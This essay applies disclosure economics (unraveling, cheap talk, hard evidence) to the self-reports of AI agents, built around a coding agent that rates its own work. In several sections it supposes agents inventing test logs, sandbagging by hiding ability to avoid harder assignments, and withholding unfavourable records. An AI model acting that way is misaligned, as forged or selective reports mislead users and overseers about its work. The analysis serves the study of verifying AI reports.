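# Verifiable Disclosure and the Unraveling Argument Applied to AI Self-Reports

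## AI self-reports, cheap talk and evidence

The unraveling argument is a result in information economics about when people choose to reveal private information. It concerns a seller who knows how good a product is, can prove it at no cost, and faces buyers who treat silence as a sign of low quality. Under those conditions, every seller except the one with the worst product discloses its quality. Economists developed the argument between 1978 and 1981 for job certificates, takeover bids and product sales, and have since used it to study why hospitals and restaurants so often don't disclose their ratings.

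AI systems raise the same question because they constantly make self-reports, which are statements about their own work, knowledge, reasoning or conduct. For example, a coding assistant says that it fixed a bug and that the tests pass, a chatbot says that it is unsure of a date, or a research assistant says that it read all forty papers on a list. Often the system, or the software around it, attaches something to support the statement, such as a quotation from a source or a log of commands. If these attachments work like the seller's proof, a user can learn a lot from a report without one. Otherwise, the user learns little from a missing attachment and may learn little from one that is present.

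The reader of a self-report usually has less information than the system that wrote it. The system has processed the files, issued the commands and received the error messages, while the reader sees only a closing paragraph. The reader could check the report by redoing the work, but that would defeat the purpose of delegating it. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, a game-theoretic study of how people come to rely on AI, Hila (2026) treats this imbalance as a basic feature of the relationship, but adds that having more information is not the same as knowing more. Hila also points out that AI output can look competent without being accurate. Users therefore have to check it themselves, and the effort this takes depends on how well they know the subject and how familiar they are with AI.

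### A coding agent and its user

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on someone's behalf, finishes a job. The quality of the work is a whole number from 1, where the program fails at its main task, to 5, where it meets every requirement. The agent knows the number, but the user doesn't and initially considers all five values equally likely. The agent can write "all done", attach a record that proves the quality, or attach nothing. The user then estimates the quality by averaging the values that still seem possible, weighted by their probabilities. With no information, the estimate is 3. The higher the estimate, the more the user relies on the work and the more the agent gains.

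Two of these assumptions may not hold for a real agent, which may not know how good its work is and may not have the motive that "gains" suggests. The second assumption does not require the agent to be hostile, though. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) presents an economic model of chatbots that compete in side-by-side comparisons during training, and assumes that they are neither loyal nor adversarial and simply seek the user's approval. Such an agent gains from a high estimate whether or not the work deserves it.

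In the theory's terms, the agent is the sender, which has private information and sends a message. The user is the receiver, who reads the message and acts. The sender's type is its private information, here the quality of its work, so a type-4 agent is one whose work has quality 4. The receiver's belief is the probability the user assigns to each type after reading the message.

An equilibrium is a pattern of messages, beliefs and actions that nobody has reason to leave. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes on these models (*Lecture 4*, 2024) give three conditions for one. First, no type of sender could do better with a different message, given how the receiver responds. Second, the receiver takes the best available action given their beliefs. Third, those beliefs match which types send which messages, so if only types 4 and 5 send a certain message, a receiver who gets it must put all the probability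 on those two types. The third condition matters most for self-reports because it rules out a user who keeps trusting a phrase that every agent uses.

### Why "all done" tells the user nothing

Cheap talk is a message that every type of sender could send freely. "All done" is cheap talk because an agent with quality-1 work can say it as easily as one with quality-5 work.

If the user takes "all done" at face value and raises the estimate to 4, while silence leaves it lower, then every type gains by writing it, including type 1, whose true quality is three points below that estimate. All five types therefore write it, the average quality behind it is 3, and the user's estimate of 4 is too high. Changing the wording does not help. If "all done and carefully tested" produced a higher estimate than "all done", every type would switch to the longer phrase. In equilibrium, all the messages in use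 must lead to the same estimate, which is 3 because the estimates must average to 3. Wolitzky lists a sender who always wants the same action from the receiver among the cases where every equilibrium is uninformative. Such an outcome is usually called a babbling equilibrium.

The loss falls hardest on the type-5 agent, which has something true and favorable to report and no way to make the report count.

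Bare assertion can convey more when the two parties' interests overlap. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on the subject, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a better-informed sender whose message influences an action that affects both sides. They found that the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth. Suppose the coding agent does best when the user's estimate is exactly one point above the truth, and worse the farther the estimate is from that point. Exact reports still fail, since a type-1 agent would claim to be type 2. But a coarse report can work, with one message for quality 1 and another for anything from 2 to 5. The two messages lead to estimates of 1 and 3.5. A type-1 agent wants an estimate of 2, which is closer to 1 than to 3.5, so it sends the low message, and each of the other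 types prefers the high one. If the agent instead always gains from a higher estimate, this division fails, because type 1 would rather have 3.5 than 1.

In one known exception, cheap talk can be informative even when the sender's wishes do not depend on the truth. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller cannot credibly claim that both are excellent, but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By inference from this example, a coding agent that delivered two modules might be believed about which is stronger, though not about how good either is. The original result is delicate because the seller is indifferent between the two messages, so, as Wolitzky notes, any small preference for one of them could determine the choice instead of the facts.

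### Statements that cannot be false

In verifiable disclosure, the sender may stay silent or be vague but cannot prove anything false. Wolitzky distinguishes it from cheap talk by the set of available messages, which depends on the truth in verifiable disclosure but is the same for every type of sender in cheap talk.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a diamond to show how vague a truthful seller can be. A seller whose diamond weighs one ounce may truthfully say that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces. The seller stays honest because the weight can be checked after the sale, and a written guarantee lets the buyer return the stone if an objective party finds it too light. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world,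 which nobody can easily verify, mainly because it isn't clear what "best" means. An AI's report of "All done" is hard to verify for the same reason, because it isn't clear what "done" means.

Milgrom (1981) formalizes the rule in *Good News and Bad News*. A salesman holds some data *x* about a product and reports a set *S* of possible values for the data. The only constraint is that *S* must contain *x*. The report is fully precise if *S* contains only *x*, and it amounts to silence if *S* contains every possible value. In the coding-agent example, a type-4 agent could prove "exactly 4", "3 or more", or nothing, but never "5". Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could impose this constraint on the salesman.

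Any type can send a costly signal, but sending it costs worse types more, so only better types find it worthwhile. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which talented workers get more schooling than others and employers infer talent from the diploma.

### Four things an agent might attach

The record in the example is idealized, since it is assumed to prove the quality. Real self-reports come with more ordinary attachments. The table shows how four kinds would look after the coding job and what produces each.

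| Attachment | What the user would receive | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The clause of the specification that asks for a feature, quoted next to the file and line numbers that implement it | The agent picks the passages and copies them |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model wrote while working toward its answer, for instance a note that one test still fails and a plan to repair it | The model, as it works |
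| Tool log | The test command, the time it ran and its output, such as 48 tests passed and 2 failed | The software that executes the agent's commands |
| Readout | A score for whether the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, match those seen when it leaves work unfinished | A separate interpretability tool, which a developer or auditor runs |

The last column matters because, in the theory, the sender cannot forge the proof. An agent that writes its own attachment has more opportunity to shape the evidence than one whose commands pass through a recorder outside its control. With a readout, the developer or auditor who ran the tool usually decides whether the user sees it, so they could be hiding bad news as well as the agent. Any of the four counts as the record in the example only if an agent with worse work could not have supplied the same thing.

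### Where the theory came from

The theory grew out of the lemons problem, which takes its name from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If buyers cannot tell good items from bad, all items sell at one price, and the owners of good ones have reason to withdraw. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered certification as an alternative to withdrawing. Using labor market examples, he described a certification process that "unravels from the top down", with the best participants separating themselves first. Dranove and Jin's (2010) review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, traces the term "unraveling" to this note.

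Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied the question to financial markets, where the law may require a bidder for a company to state why it is buying shares. The following year, Grossman generalized their result to a seller with no competitors. He thought the case of free entry fairly obvious, since good sellers would disclose to distinguish themselves from bad ones. He showed that even a monopolist, who has no rivals, cannot profit from vagueness, because customers with rational expectations assume the worst quality consistent with whatever the seller discloses.

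Milgrom reached the same conclusion, also in 1981, for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party selects the data a decision-maker sees. He credited the proof essentially to Grossman and thought the model could apply to courtrooms and regulatory hearings as well as sales. Crawford and Sobel's paper on cheap talk, which deals with statements that can't be proved, came out a year later. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper on cases between the two, sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into these two traditions.

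### What researchers have applied to AI

Very little published work applies these models to what an AI system reports about itself, and most applications concern related questions. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) applies the unraveling argument to the benchmark scores and "model cards", or summary documents, that companies publish about their AI systems, and warns that developers can select what goes into them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) considers disclosure by the AI agent itself. It assumes that an agent can conceal a capability it has but cannot fake one it lacks, the asymmetry that Grossman and Milgrom rely on. However, the private fact there is what the agent can do, while a user who reads "all done" wants to know what it did. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests the honesty of language models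 as advisers whose preferences differ from those of the person they advise, but it uses a cheap-talk setting, in which nobody can prove their claims.

Hila comes closest to addressing self-reports, with a scale that ranks verifiable disclosure above cheap talk in trustworthiness and recommends that users demand it. The recommended methods include prompts that require evidence, checks by other AI agents and records of where information came from. But Hila defines verifiable disclosure as material that makes checking easier for the user, which is weaker than the economists' definition. A citation with a page number is quick to check but may still be wrong, whereas the seller in Grossman's model cannot make a false statement. Hila also places the incentive with AI companies, which may earn more from output that looks trustworthy than from output that users can verify. Hila does not model this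 formally or work out what a user should conclude when an agent provides no evidence. That step, and most of the links between the theorem and particular kinds of AI evidence, must be inferred from economists' models of sellers.

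## The unraveling argument, premise by premise

Suppose the coding agent has a record that proves the quality of its work and can attach it without effort or expense, and the user knows both facts. As before, quality runs from 1 to 5, all five values are equally likely, and the agent gains from a higher estimate.

### The proof

If no agent attaches its record, the user learns nothing from silence and estimates the quality at 3. An agent with quality-5 work could raise the estimate to 5 by attaching its record, and one with quality-4 work could raise it to 4, so both do. The user can now infer that a silent agent has quality 1, 2 or 3, and the estimate after silence falls to 2. An agent with quality-3 work can then raise the estimate to 3 by disclosing, so it does too. The remaining silent agents average 1.5, so those with quality-2 work also disclose. Only agents with quality-1 work stay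 silent, so a user who sees no record concludes that the quality is 1.

Type 1 gets an estimate of 1 whether it discloses or not, so the theory gives it no reason to volunteer bad news. Smith points out in the Stanford slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that company managers often disclose bad news anyway, and suggests that they care about their reputation or fear lawsuits. An agent that admits that its work fails would also need some motive outside the theory.

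The rounds are only a way to find the equilibrium, in which the user expects silence to mean 1 from the start. The reasoning doesn't depend on the number of types, because the best member of any silent group is above the group's average and gains by disclosing. Smith illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 prefers to reveal. The students who are still silent then average 2.45, and so on down.

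This chain covers silence but not vague reports, such as proof that an agent's quality is "3 or more". Milgrom has a short proof that covers every vague report at once. An agent can always prove its exact quality, so whatever it reports in equilibrium must lead to an estimate at least that high. The five types must therefore get estimates of at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3. But a user whose beliefs match the agents' behavior is right on average, so the estimates can't average more than 3. Each type's estimate must therefore equal its true quality.

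Milgrom's general result is that the salesman fully discloses in every sequential equilibrium. This concept, from David Kreps and Robert Wilson, is stricter than the usual equilibrium concept and requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, even one the buyer never expected to receive. Without this requirement, there is another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom considered such a buyer unreasonable. The equivalent for AI is a user who has stopped opening logs and an agent that has stopped attaching them. That seems quite possible to me in practice, even though the theory excludes it.

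### The skeptical strategy

Full disclosure depends on how the user would treat a vague report. Under the skeptical strategy, the user assumes the lowest quality consistent with what the agent has proved. The user then estimates 3 if the agent reports "3 or more", and 1 if the agent is silent. In Milgrom's example, a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

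Such a user gives a type-4 agent an estimate of 4 if it proves either "exactly 4" or "4 or more", but only 3 if it proves "3 or more". The agent therefore has to prove only that its work is at least as good as it really is. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) states this as a general condition for cases where every type wants to seem as good as possible. This should make the theorem easier to apply to software, because a passing test can show that a program does at least one particular thing, but hardly any test could show that it does nothing more.

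A skeptical user needs to know a lot. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A user who has never heard of a certain kind of security flaw won't notice that the agent attached no test for it. A second agent rewarded for finding faults in the first agent's work might supply the opposing interest.

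Limited time hurts a skeptical user less than limited knowledge does. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows as many of the most favorable items as the buyer can absorb, and the buyer assumes that each missing item is no better than the worst one shown. A user with time for three test scores out of ten would see the best three and assume the other seven are no better than the worst of those. The user learns less than under full disclosure but isn't systematically misled.

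### The six premises

The proof uses six premises. The AI counterparts below are inferences, since the economists were writing about sellers and firms.

1. The sender knows its type. An agent that can't tell good work from bad has no reason to disclose one and hide the other, so the chain never starts and the estimate after silence stays at 3. Milgrom needs only a weaker premise, that the salesman knows his own data, but the buyer then learns what the data support, which may not be the truth. The AI counterpart is an agent that misunderstood the task and can disclose everything it knows without revealing the mistake.

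2. The receiver knows that the sender knows, and that it has proof. If some silent agents simply have no record, silence includes good work as well as bad, and the estimate stops falling before it reaches 1, a problem that Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, traces to senders who cannot prove their lack of evidence. The AI counterpart is a user who doesn't know whether the agent ran any tests.

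3. The sender can prove every true claim and no false one. If type 3 had no way to prove its quality, it would have to stay silent, the estimate after silence would stop at 2, and type 1 would appear one point better than it is. If type 2 could forge the record of type 5, every type would attach that record and it would become cheap talk. The AI counterparts are qualities that tests don't measure, such as readable code, and a test log that the agent made up.

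4. Disclosure is free. Each type leaves the silent group only if it gains by doing so, and these gains shrink along the chain, from two points for type 5 at the start to half a point for type 2 at the end. A cost above half a point can therefore stop the last step. The AI counterparts include the time and computing power needed to run tests, and the risk that a detailed log will reveal confidential code.

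5. The sender always prefers a higher estimate, and the receiver knows this. A type-5 agent that would rather pass for a 3 has no reason to disclose, and a user who takes its silence to mean 1 is badly wrong. If the user doesn't know what the agent prefers, it isn't clear which type to suspect. The AI counterpart is a model that hides its ability to avoid harder assignments, though whether models have such motives, or the seller's, is an empirical question.

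6. The receiver can read the evidence and draws the skeptical inference. If the user can't read the record, attaching it does not help type 5, and if the user treats silence as average, types 1 and 2 gain by staying silent. In laboratory experiments, Jin (2015) found that receivers without repeated feedback were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information. The AI counterpart is a user who reads only the agent's closing summary.

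When the second premise fails, too much suspicion can also prevent disclosure. Jiang describes a hedge fund manager who may show only the recent part of a trading record to investors who don't know how long the full record is. In one equilibrium the manager shows nothing, because investors would assume that any returns shown left out many earlier losses. This can't happen in the coding-agent example, where a record that proves "exactly 4" leaves nothing to suspect.

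### When disclosure has a cost

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. Smith explains that the cost may come from producing and verifying the information, or from revealing something competitors can use. Suppose attaching the record costs the agent 0.6 points, on the same scale as the estimate. A type-4 agent that discloses then ends up with 3.4 points.

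| Types still silent | Estimate after silence | Who discloses if it is free | Who discloses if it costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 4, for a net 3.4, and 5, for a net 4.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 3, for a net 2.4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Nobody, since type 2 would net only 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody | The chain has already stopped |

The unraveling stops with types 1 and 2 silent. A missing record now indicates an average quality of 1.5, and a user who always takes silence to mean quality 1 would underestimate type 2 by one point.

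The same cost also supports a second equilibrium. If the user expects only type 1 to stay silent, the user estimates a silent agent at 1, so type 2 prefers to disclose for a net 1.4, and the user's expectation is correct. Smith proves that when two such equilibria exist, no sender is worse off in the one with more silence and some are better off. Here type 1 gets 1.5 instead of 1, type 2 gets 1.5 instead of 1.4, and the other types get the same in both. The user learns more in the equilibrium with less silence. This suggests that a user could push agents toward that equilibrium by making it clear that missing records will count as failures, provided the agents believe it.

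The second equilibrium arises because quality comes in whole numbers. In Smith's continuous version, the lowest quality *T* that an agent discloses satisfies *T* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*], where *c* is the cost, *x* is the quality and E[*x* | *x* ≤ *T*] is the average quality at or below *T*. If quality is spread evenly from 1 to 5, that average is (1 + *T*)/2, so *T* = 1 + 2*c*. At a cost of 0.6, agents with quality below 2.2 stay silent, and their estimated quality is 1.6.

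*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes a later result of Verrecchia's that more precise information lowers the disclosure threshold, because withholding it does the firm more harm. The coding-agent example shows the same effect if the record is noisy and the five possible results move the user's estimate only to 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. At a cost of 0.6, the top two results are still worth disclosing. But the bottom three average 2.5, and an agent with the middle result would net only 2.4 by disclosing it, so the chain stops one step earlier than with a perfect record. An agent should therefore be less willing to pay for a superficial test than for a thorough one that costs the same.

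This disclosure leaves agents worse off on average, because it is costly and the estimates average 3 however much they disclose. With types 1 and 2 silent, three of the five types incur the 0.6 cost, and the average payoff drops to 2.64. An agent that could commit before knowing the quality of its work would choose never to disclose, as Smith notes of firms. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers do too little or too much costly testing and reporting. In this example agents disclose more than they would like, but the information may be worth more to the user than it costs.

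A common criticism of these models, which Smith mentions, is that they assume the same disclosure cost for every type. Suppose instead that disclosure is free for types 1 to 4 but lowers type 5's payoff by 2.5 points, perhaps because its log reveals a technique that rivals could copy. Types 3 and 4 disclose, while types 1, 2 and 5 stay silent, for an average of about 2.7. Type 5 stays silent because disclosing would leave it with only 2.5. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer with a similar outcome, in which firms disclose only moderate values because very good news would provoke a harmful response from someone else.

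For AI systems, it also matters who pays for disclosure and who controls it. If a user pays for the computing time the tests use, the expense does not discourage the agent from running them unless its training rewarded it for keeping costs low. If the developer decides which logs users can see, it could hide even excellent records for fear of being copied.

### Senders who gain from uncertainty

Disclosure can also fail when it is free and the sender can prove every claim. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies senders who never strictly gain by fully revealing their type. Its main example is a buyer (the sender) who can prove how much a product is worth to her before a monopolist (the receiver) sets a price. If she proves that it is worth 4 to her, he charges 4 and she gains nothing from the purchase.

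Suppose the buyer's value is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the product costs nothing to make. If every buyer stays silent, the monopolist does best by charging 3. Three in five buyers accept, so the average revenue per buyer is 1.8. A price of 2 or 4 would bring in 1.6, and a price of 1 or 5 would bring in 1. Buyers with values of 4 and 5 gain 1 and 2, which they would lose by proving their values. Buyers with lower values gain nothing whether they stay silent or disclose. No buyer has a reason to disclose, so unraveling never starts.

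The monopolist can still be skeptical, but he would then assume the highest value consistent with the buyer's report. If he would respond to any unexpected report by charging that value, no buyer gains by making one. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because he could treat silence as a sign that the value is 5. Between these extremes, buyers might prove only that their value is 1, that it is 2 or 3, or that it is 4 or 5. The monopolist would then charge 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and buyers with values of 3 and 5 would each gain 1.

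Ali and colleagues show how wide this range of outcomes is. They assume that senders favor uncertainty, that every report has a worst-case type, which no other type able to send the report would want to imitate, and that small changes in the receiver's beliefs needn't change the outcome much. Under these assumptions, voluntary disclosure can produce almost any average payoffs that the sender could have achieved by committing in advance to a rule for revealing information. The result holds when types lie on a continuous scale, and also when there is a finite list of types, if each is unlikely enough.

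The sender must favor uncertainty after learning its type, not just before. Suppose the coding agent's payoff is the square root of the user's estimate, which makes it risk-averse. Before it knows its quality, it prefers that the user learn nothing (a payoff of about 1.73) rather than everything (an average payoff of about 1.68). But once it knows that its quality is 5, disclosure gives it about 2.24, and unraveling starts as usual. Ali and colleagues use such a sender to show that the classical result returns when their first assumption fails.

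The pricing example comes from work that doesn't discuss AI, but it is easy to adapt to AI agents. Suppose a user sets an agent's workload after seeing proof of how much it can handle, and the agent prefers to have spare capacity. If it proves that it can handle five tasks an hour, it gets five, but if it stays silent, it may get three. Such an agent could stay silent because it is very capable, and a user who took its silence as proof of low ability would be mistaken. An agent could also withhold proof of how well it did finished work if users respond to an excellent record by demanding more the next time.

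### Preferences that don't point one way

Many senders have goals other than the highest possible estimate or uncertainty for its own sake. To analyze them, Hagenbach and colleagues use a masquerade relation, drawing an arrow from one type to another whenever the first would gain if the receiver mistook it for the second. A worst-case type for a report is one that receives no arrow from any other type able to send that report. The receiver can safely attribute the report to that type, because no other type able to send it would gain from the mistake.

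Full disclosure is then possible if every available report has a worst-case type and each type is the worst case for a report of its own. These conditions are also necessary if the receiver always attributes an unexpected report to a single type. They guarantee that a fully revealing equilibrium exists but, unlike Milgrom's result, don't rule out equilibria in which the sender reveals less.

The first condition holds whenever the arrows form no loop. They form none if every type wants the highest estimate. They also form none for the earlier coding agent, which does best when the estimate is one point above the truth, because its arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to 5, with none pointing back. This agent could report its quality only coarsely with cheap talk, but it can disclose it exactly with provable records. Hagenbach and colleagues also rule out loops when any gain one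 type gets from posing as a higher type persists for all types above it.

If the types' wishes to imitate one another form a loop, giving the sender more vague reports can prevent full disclosure. Hagenbach and colleagues give an example with four types in which full disclosure is possible until the sender gains one more report, which proves only that its type is one of a particular three. Whichever of the three the receiver assumes sent that report, another of them would like to be mistaken for that type and so gains by sending it. When there are no loops, additional reports never remove the fully revealing equilibrium.

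A loop can also arise when the receiver doesn't know which way the sender is biased. In another of their examples, an adviser has evidence for either policy A or policy B and privately favors one of them. An adviser who favors A but holds evidence for B would like to be mistaken for one who favors B but holds evidence for A, and vice versa. The receiver therefore has no worst-case type to assume when the adviser stays silent. A user would face the same problem when asking an AI assistant to compare two software libraries without knowing which one it tends to favor. If the assistant shows no test results, the user can't tell which library the missing results would have supported. The user could respond by adopting neither library, but this gets the assistant to disclose the results only if the user likes adopting neither at least as much as choosing at random, and the assistant likes it less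 than having the user adopt its less favored library.

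## What makes a message hard evidence

Unraveling depends on hard evidence, which economists define as a message that only some types are able to send. Even a detailed, polished and accurate message doesn't qualify if every type could have sent it.

### What a message proves

A message is hard evidence if it rules out at least one type of sender. Let M(*t*) be the set of messages that type *t* can send. A receiver who gets message *m* can rule out every type whose set doesn't contain *m*, which leaves the types in {*t* : *m* ∈ M(*t*)}. In the coding-agent example, "all done" belongs to all five sets, so it rules out nothing. A record that proves "3 or more" belongs only to M(3), M(4) and M(5), so it rules out 1 and 2.

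Cheap talk is the case where M(*t*) is the same for every type. At the other extreme, *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) defines full verifiability, where each type has a message that no other type can send. Grossman and Milgrom's model lets the sender report any set of types that includes the true one. With five types, there are 31 possible reports, and each type can send 16 of them. Ali and colleagues use the same rule and require the receiver to assign zero probability to any type that the message rules out.

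A message can prove less than it seems to. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), gives the example of a house deed with the holder's name on it. The deed proves only that the holder either has owned a house or has acquired a forged document. Similarly, a test log in an agent's report proves only that either the tests ran or the agent made up the log. An agent that can forge logs is one more possible type, and the log is hard evidence of good work only if the user can dismiss that type.

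Proof can also work in only one direction. In another of the survey's examples, a pianist can prove her skill by playing a sonata, but someone who can't play has no way to prove it, because a skilled pianist could also play badly on purpose. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, name two key features of hard evidence. Its existence depends on the facts, and only the party that holds it can decide whether to present it. In their example, someone may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. He can show the coin only if he found it, but he can also hide it, and nobody can search every hiding place.

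### Partial verifiability

Between cheap talk and full verifiability, a type can imitate some types but not others. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied rules for dealing with such a sender and asked when the revelation principle still holds. Under this principle, if a set of rules can produce an outcome, so can simpler rules that ask each type to name itself and give it no reason to lie.

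The condition they found concerns chains of imitation. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), a later paper, explains related conditions this way: if one type can mimic a second, it can also mimic any type that the second can mimic. An agent that holds a set of files satisfies this, because a type-5 agent can withhold one file to look like type 4, and a second file as well to look like type 3. The condition fails if users miss small understatements but notice large ones. A type-5 agent might then pass for type 4, and a type-4 agent for type 3, but users would see through a type-5 agent posing as type 3.

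Bull and Watson argue that real evidence commonly meets the condition, while Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest it may be too restrictive. Bull and Watson's view seems right for logs and documents that an agent can leave out one by one. It is less convincing for behavior, since a skilled programmer may find it hard to imitate a very poor one.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply partial verifiability to AI agents. In their main illustration, one agent can pass for another if it can take every action the other can and has information at least as good. A high score on a difficult exam therefore proves ability, but a low score may come from a capable agent that underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

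That ordering covers only what an agent can do and know. An agent can back up a claim about its abilities with a demonstration, but it has no similar way to show that it was trying to help. Two agents with equal abilities but different aims can each claim the other's aims, so a statement about aims remains cheap talk unless something else restricts it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* likewise allows for objectives and beliefs that nobody can verify.

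### Presenting all the evidence at once

Two pieces of evidence can prove more together than either does alone. Suppose a program may be fast, secure, both or neither. An agent can show a passed speed test only if the program is fast, and a passed security test only if it is secure. The table adapts an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues about pianists who know different kinds of music but may have time to play only one piece.

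| Program | Results the agent holds | Most it can prove with one result | Most it can prove with all its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fast nor secure | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fast only | Speed | Fast, and possibly secure | Fast, and possibly secure |
| Secure only | Security | Secure, and possibly fast | Secure, and possibly fast |
| Fast and secure | Speed and security | Fast, or secure, but not both | Fast and secure |

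If the agent can show only one result, the best program looks no better than one with a single merit. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied senders with limited ability to prove their claims. Their full reports condition holds when each type has a single message that proves everything its messages could prove together. Bull and Watson call an equivalent condition normality and point out that it holds whenever senders can freely present any combination of their documents. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, describe each message as partial proof of the sender's type. They also separate the case where senders can present every combination of messages from the case where they can't.

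An AI agent can usually attach as many files as it likes, so the user's time is more likely to limit how much evidence gets checked. A user who can read only one result may still be able to learn whether the agent has both, by choosing at random which one to see. Ben-Porath and colleagues trace this idea to a 2004 paper by Glazer and Rubinstein. Suppose the agent first says whether its program is fast, secure or both. If it claims both, the user flips a coin to choose which result to see, then gives the agent 1 point if it produces the result and takes away 10 if it can't. An agent with only one of the results would lose 4.5 points on average by claiming both, so only an agent with both makes the claim. This works only if the agent makes its claim before it learns which result the user wants, and if the user can impose the penalty. Ben-Porath and colleagues concede that such large penalties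 are unnatural in many settings.

### Imperfect evidence and forgery

Few real attachments rule out a type completely. A faulty program sometimes passes a test, and an agent sometimes invents a log. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, model evidence of this kind as a random signal that may be correlated with the sender's type. The likelihood ratio measures its strength:

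L(*m*) = P(a good type can produce *m*) / P(a bad type can produce *m*)

The strength of an item as evidence depends on a ratio: the probability that an agent can produce the item if its work is good, divided by the probability that it can if its work is bad. If every agent that can produce the item does so, a user who sees it multiplies the prior odds that the work is good by this ratio. The ratio is infinite for perfect hard evidence, because an agent whose work is bad can never produce it. Cheap talk has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

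Suppose the program is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a test passes 96% of sound programs and 12% of faulty ones. A genuine passing log then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the user's belief that the program is sound from 50% to 89%. Now suppose an agent without a passing log sometimes invents one, and the user can't tell invented logs from genuine ones.

| Chance that an agent without a passing log invents one | Sound programs with a log | Faulty programs with a log | Likelihood ratio | User's belief that the program is sound |
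|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 12% | 8 | 89% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 20.8% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 50% | 98% | 56% | 1.75 | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

Forgery thus moves the ratio toward 1, which makes the log more like cheap talk. It also limits how much a better test can help. If agents without a passing log forge one with probability *f*, at least a fraction *f* of agents with faulty programs can show a log, so the ratio can't exceed 1/*f*. At a forgery rate of 10%, even a perfect test has a ratio of only 10. A developer in that position would gain more from preventing forgery than from writing better tests.

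Philosophers have had a similar argument about video. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Don Fallis argues that people trust recordings partly because they used to be hard to fake, and that videos will carry less information once fakes are easy to make. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies that deepfakes may produce more false positives and still pose a negligible threat. Both can be right, depending on how common fakes are. A forgery rate of one in a thousand would only lower the ratio in the example from 8 to about 7.9.

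The cost of forgery also matters. The classical models assume that a sender either has an item and can show it at no cost, or can't produce it at all. *Score-based mechanisms* places moderate costs of misreporting between these extremes. Suppose that forging a quality record costs the coding agent 2.5 points and that the user takes every record at face value. Types 1 and 2 would gain 4 and 3 points by passing for type 5, so they forge the record. Types 3 and 4 would gain only 2 and 1, so they don't. The cost prevents only the smaller exaggerations.

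Detection can keep the ratio high even if many agents try to forge logs. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes partial verification, which limits the types a sender can claim to be, from probabilistic verification, which catches a false claim with some probability. If every agent without a passing log forged one and the user caught nine in ten forgeries, a log that survived the user's check would have a ratio of 4.6, as in the table's second row.

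### Three tests for an attachment

The definition suggests three working tests for anything an AI system attaches to a self-report. The economists don't list these tests, which are inferences from the theory.

1. Availability: could the system have produced the item if the claim were false?
2. Relevance: does the item bear on the claim made?
3. Completeness: does the item show that the system left out nothing relevant?

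Whether a message passes the availability test doesn't depend on the sender's honesty. Suppose an agent misreads its test output and sincerely reports that every test passed. The report is not hard evidence, because an agent with a failing program was able to send it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe evidence as information that establishes facts whatever the presenter's incentives, and good intentions don't give a report that property. Even a perfect lie detector would prove only that the agent believed its report. If the agent attached the raw output, a user could see the failures there, but a user who read only the agent's summary would miss them.

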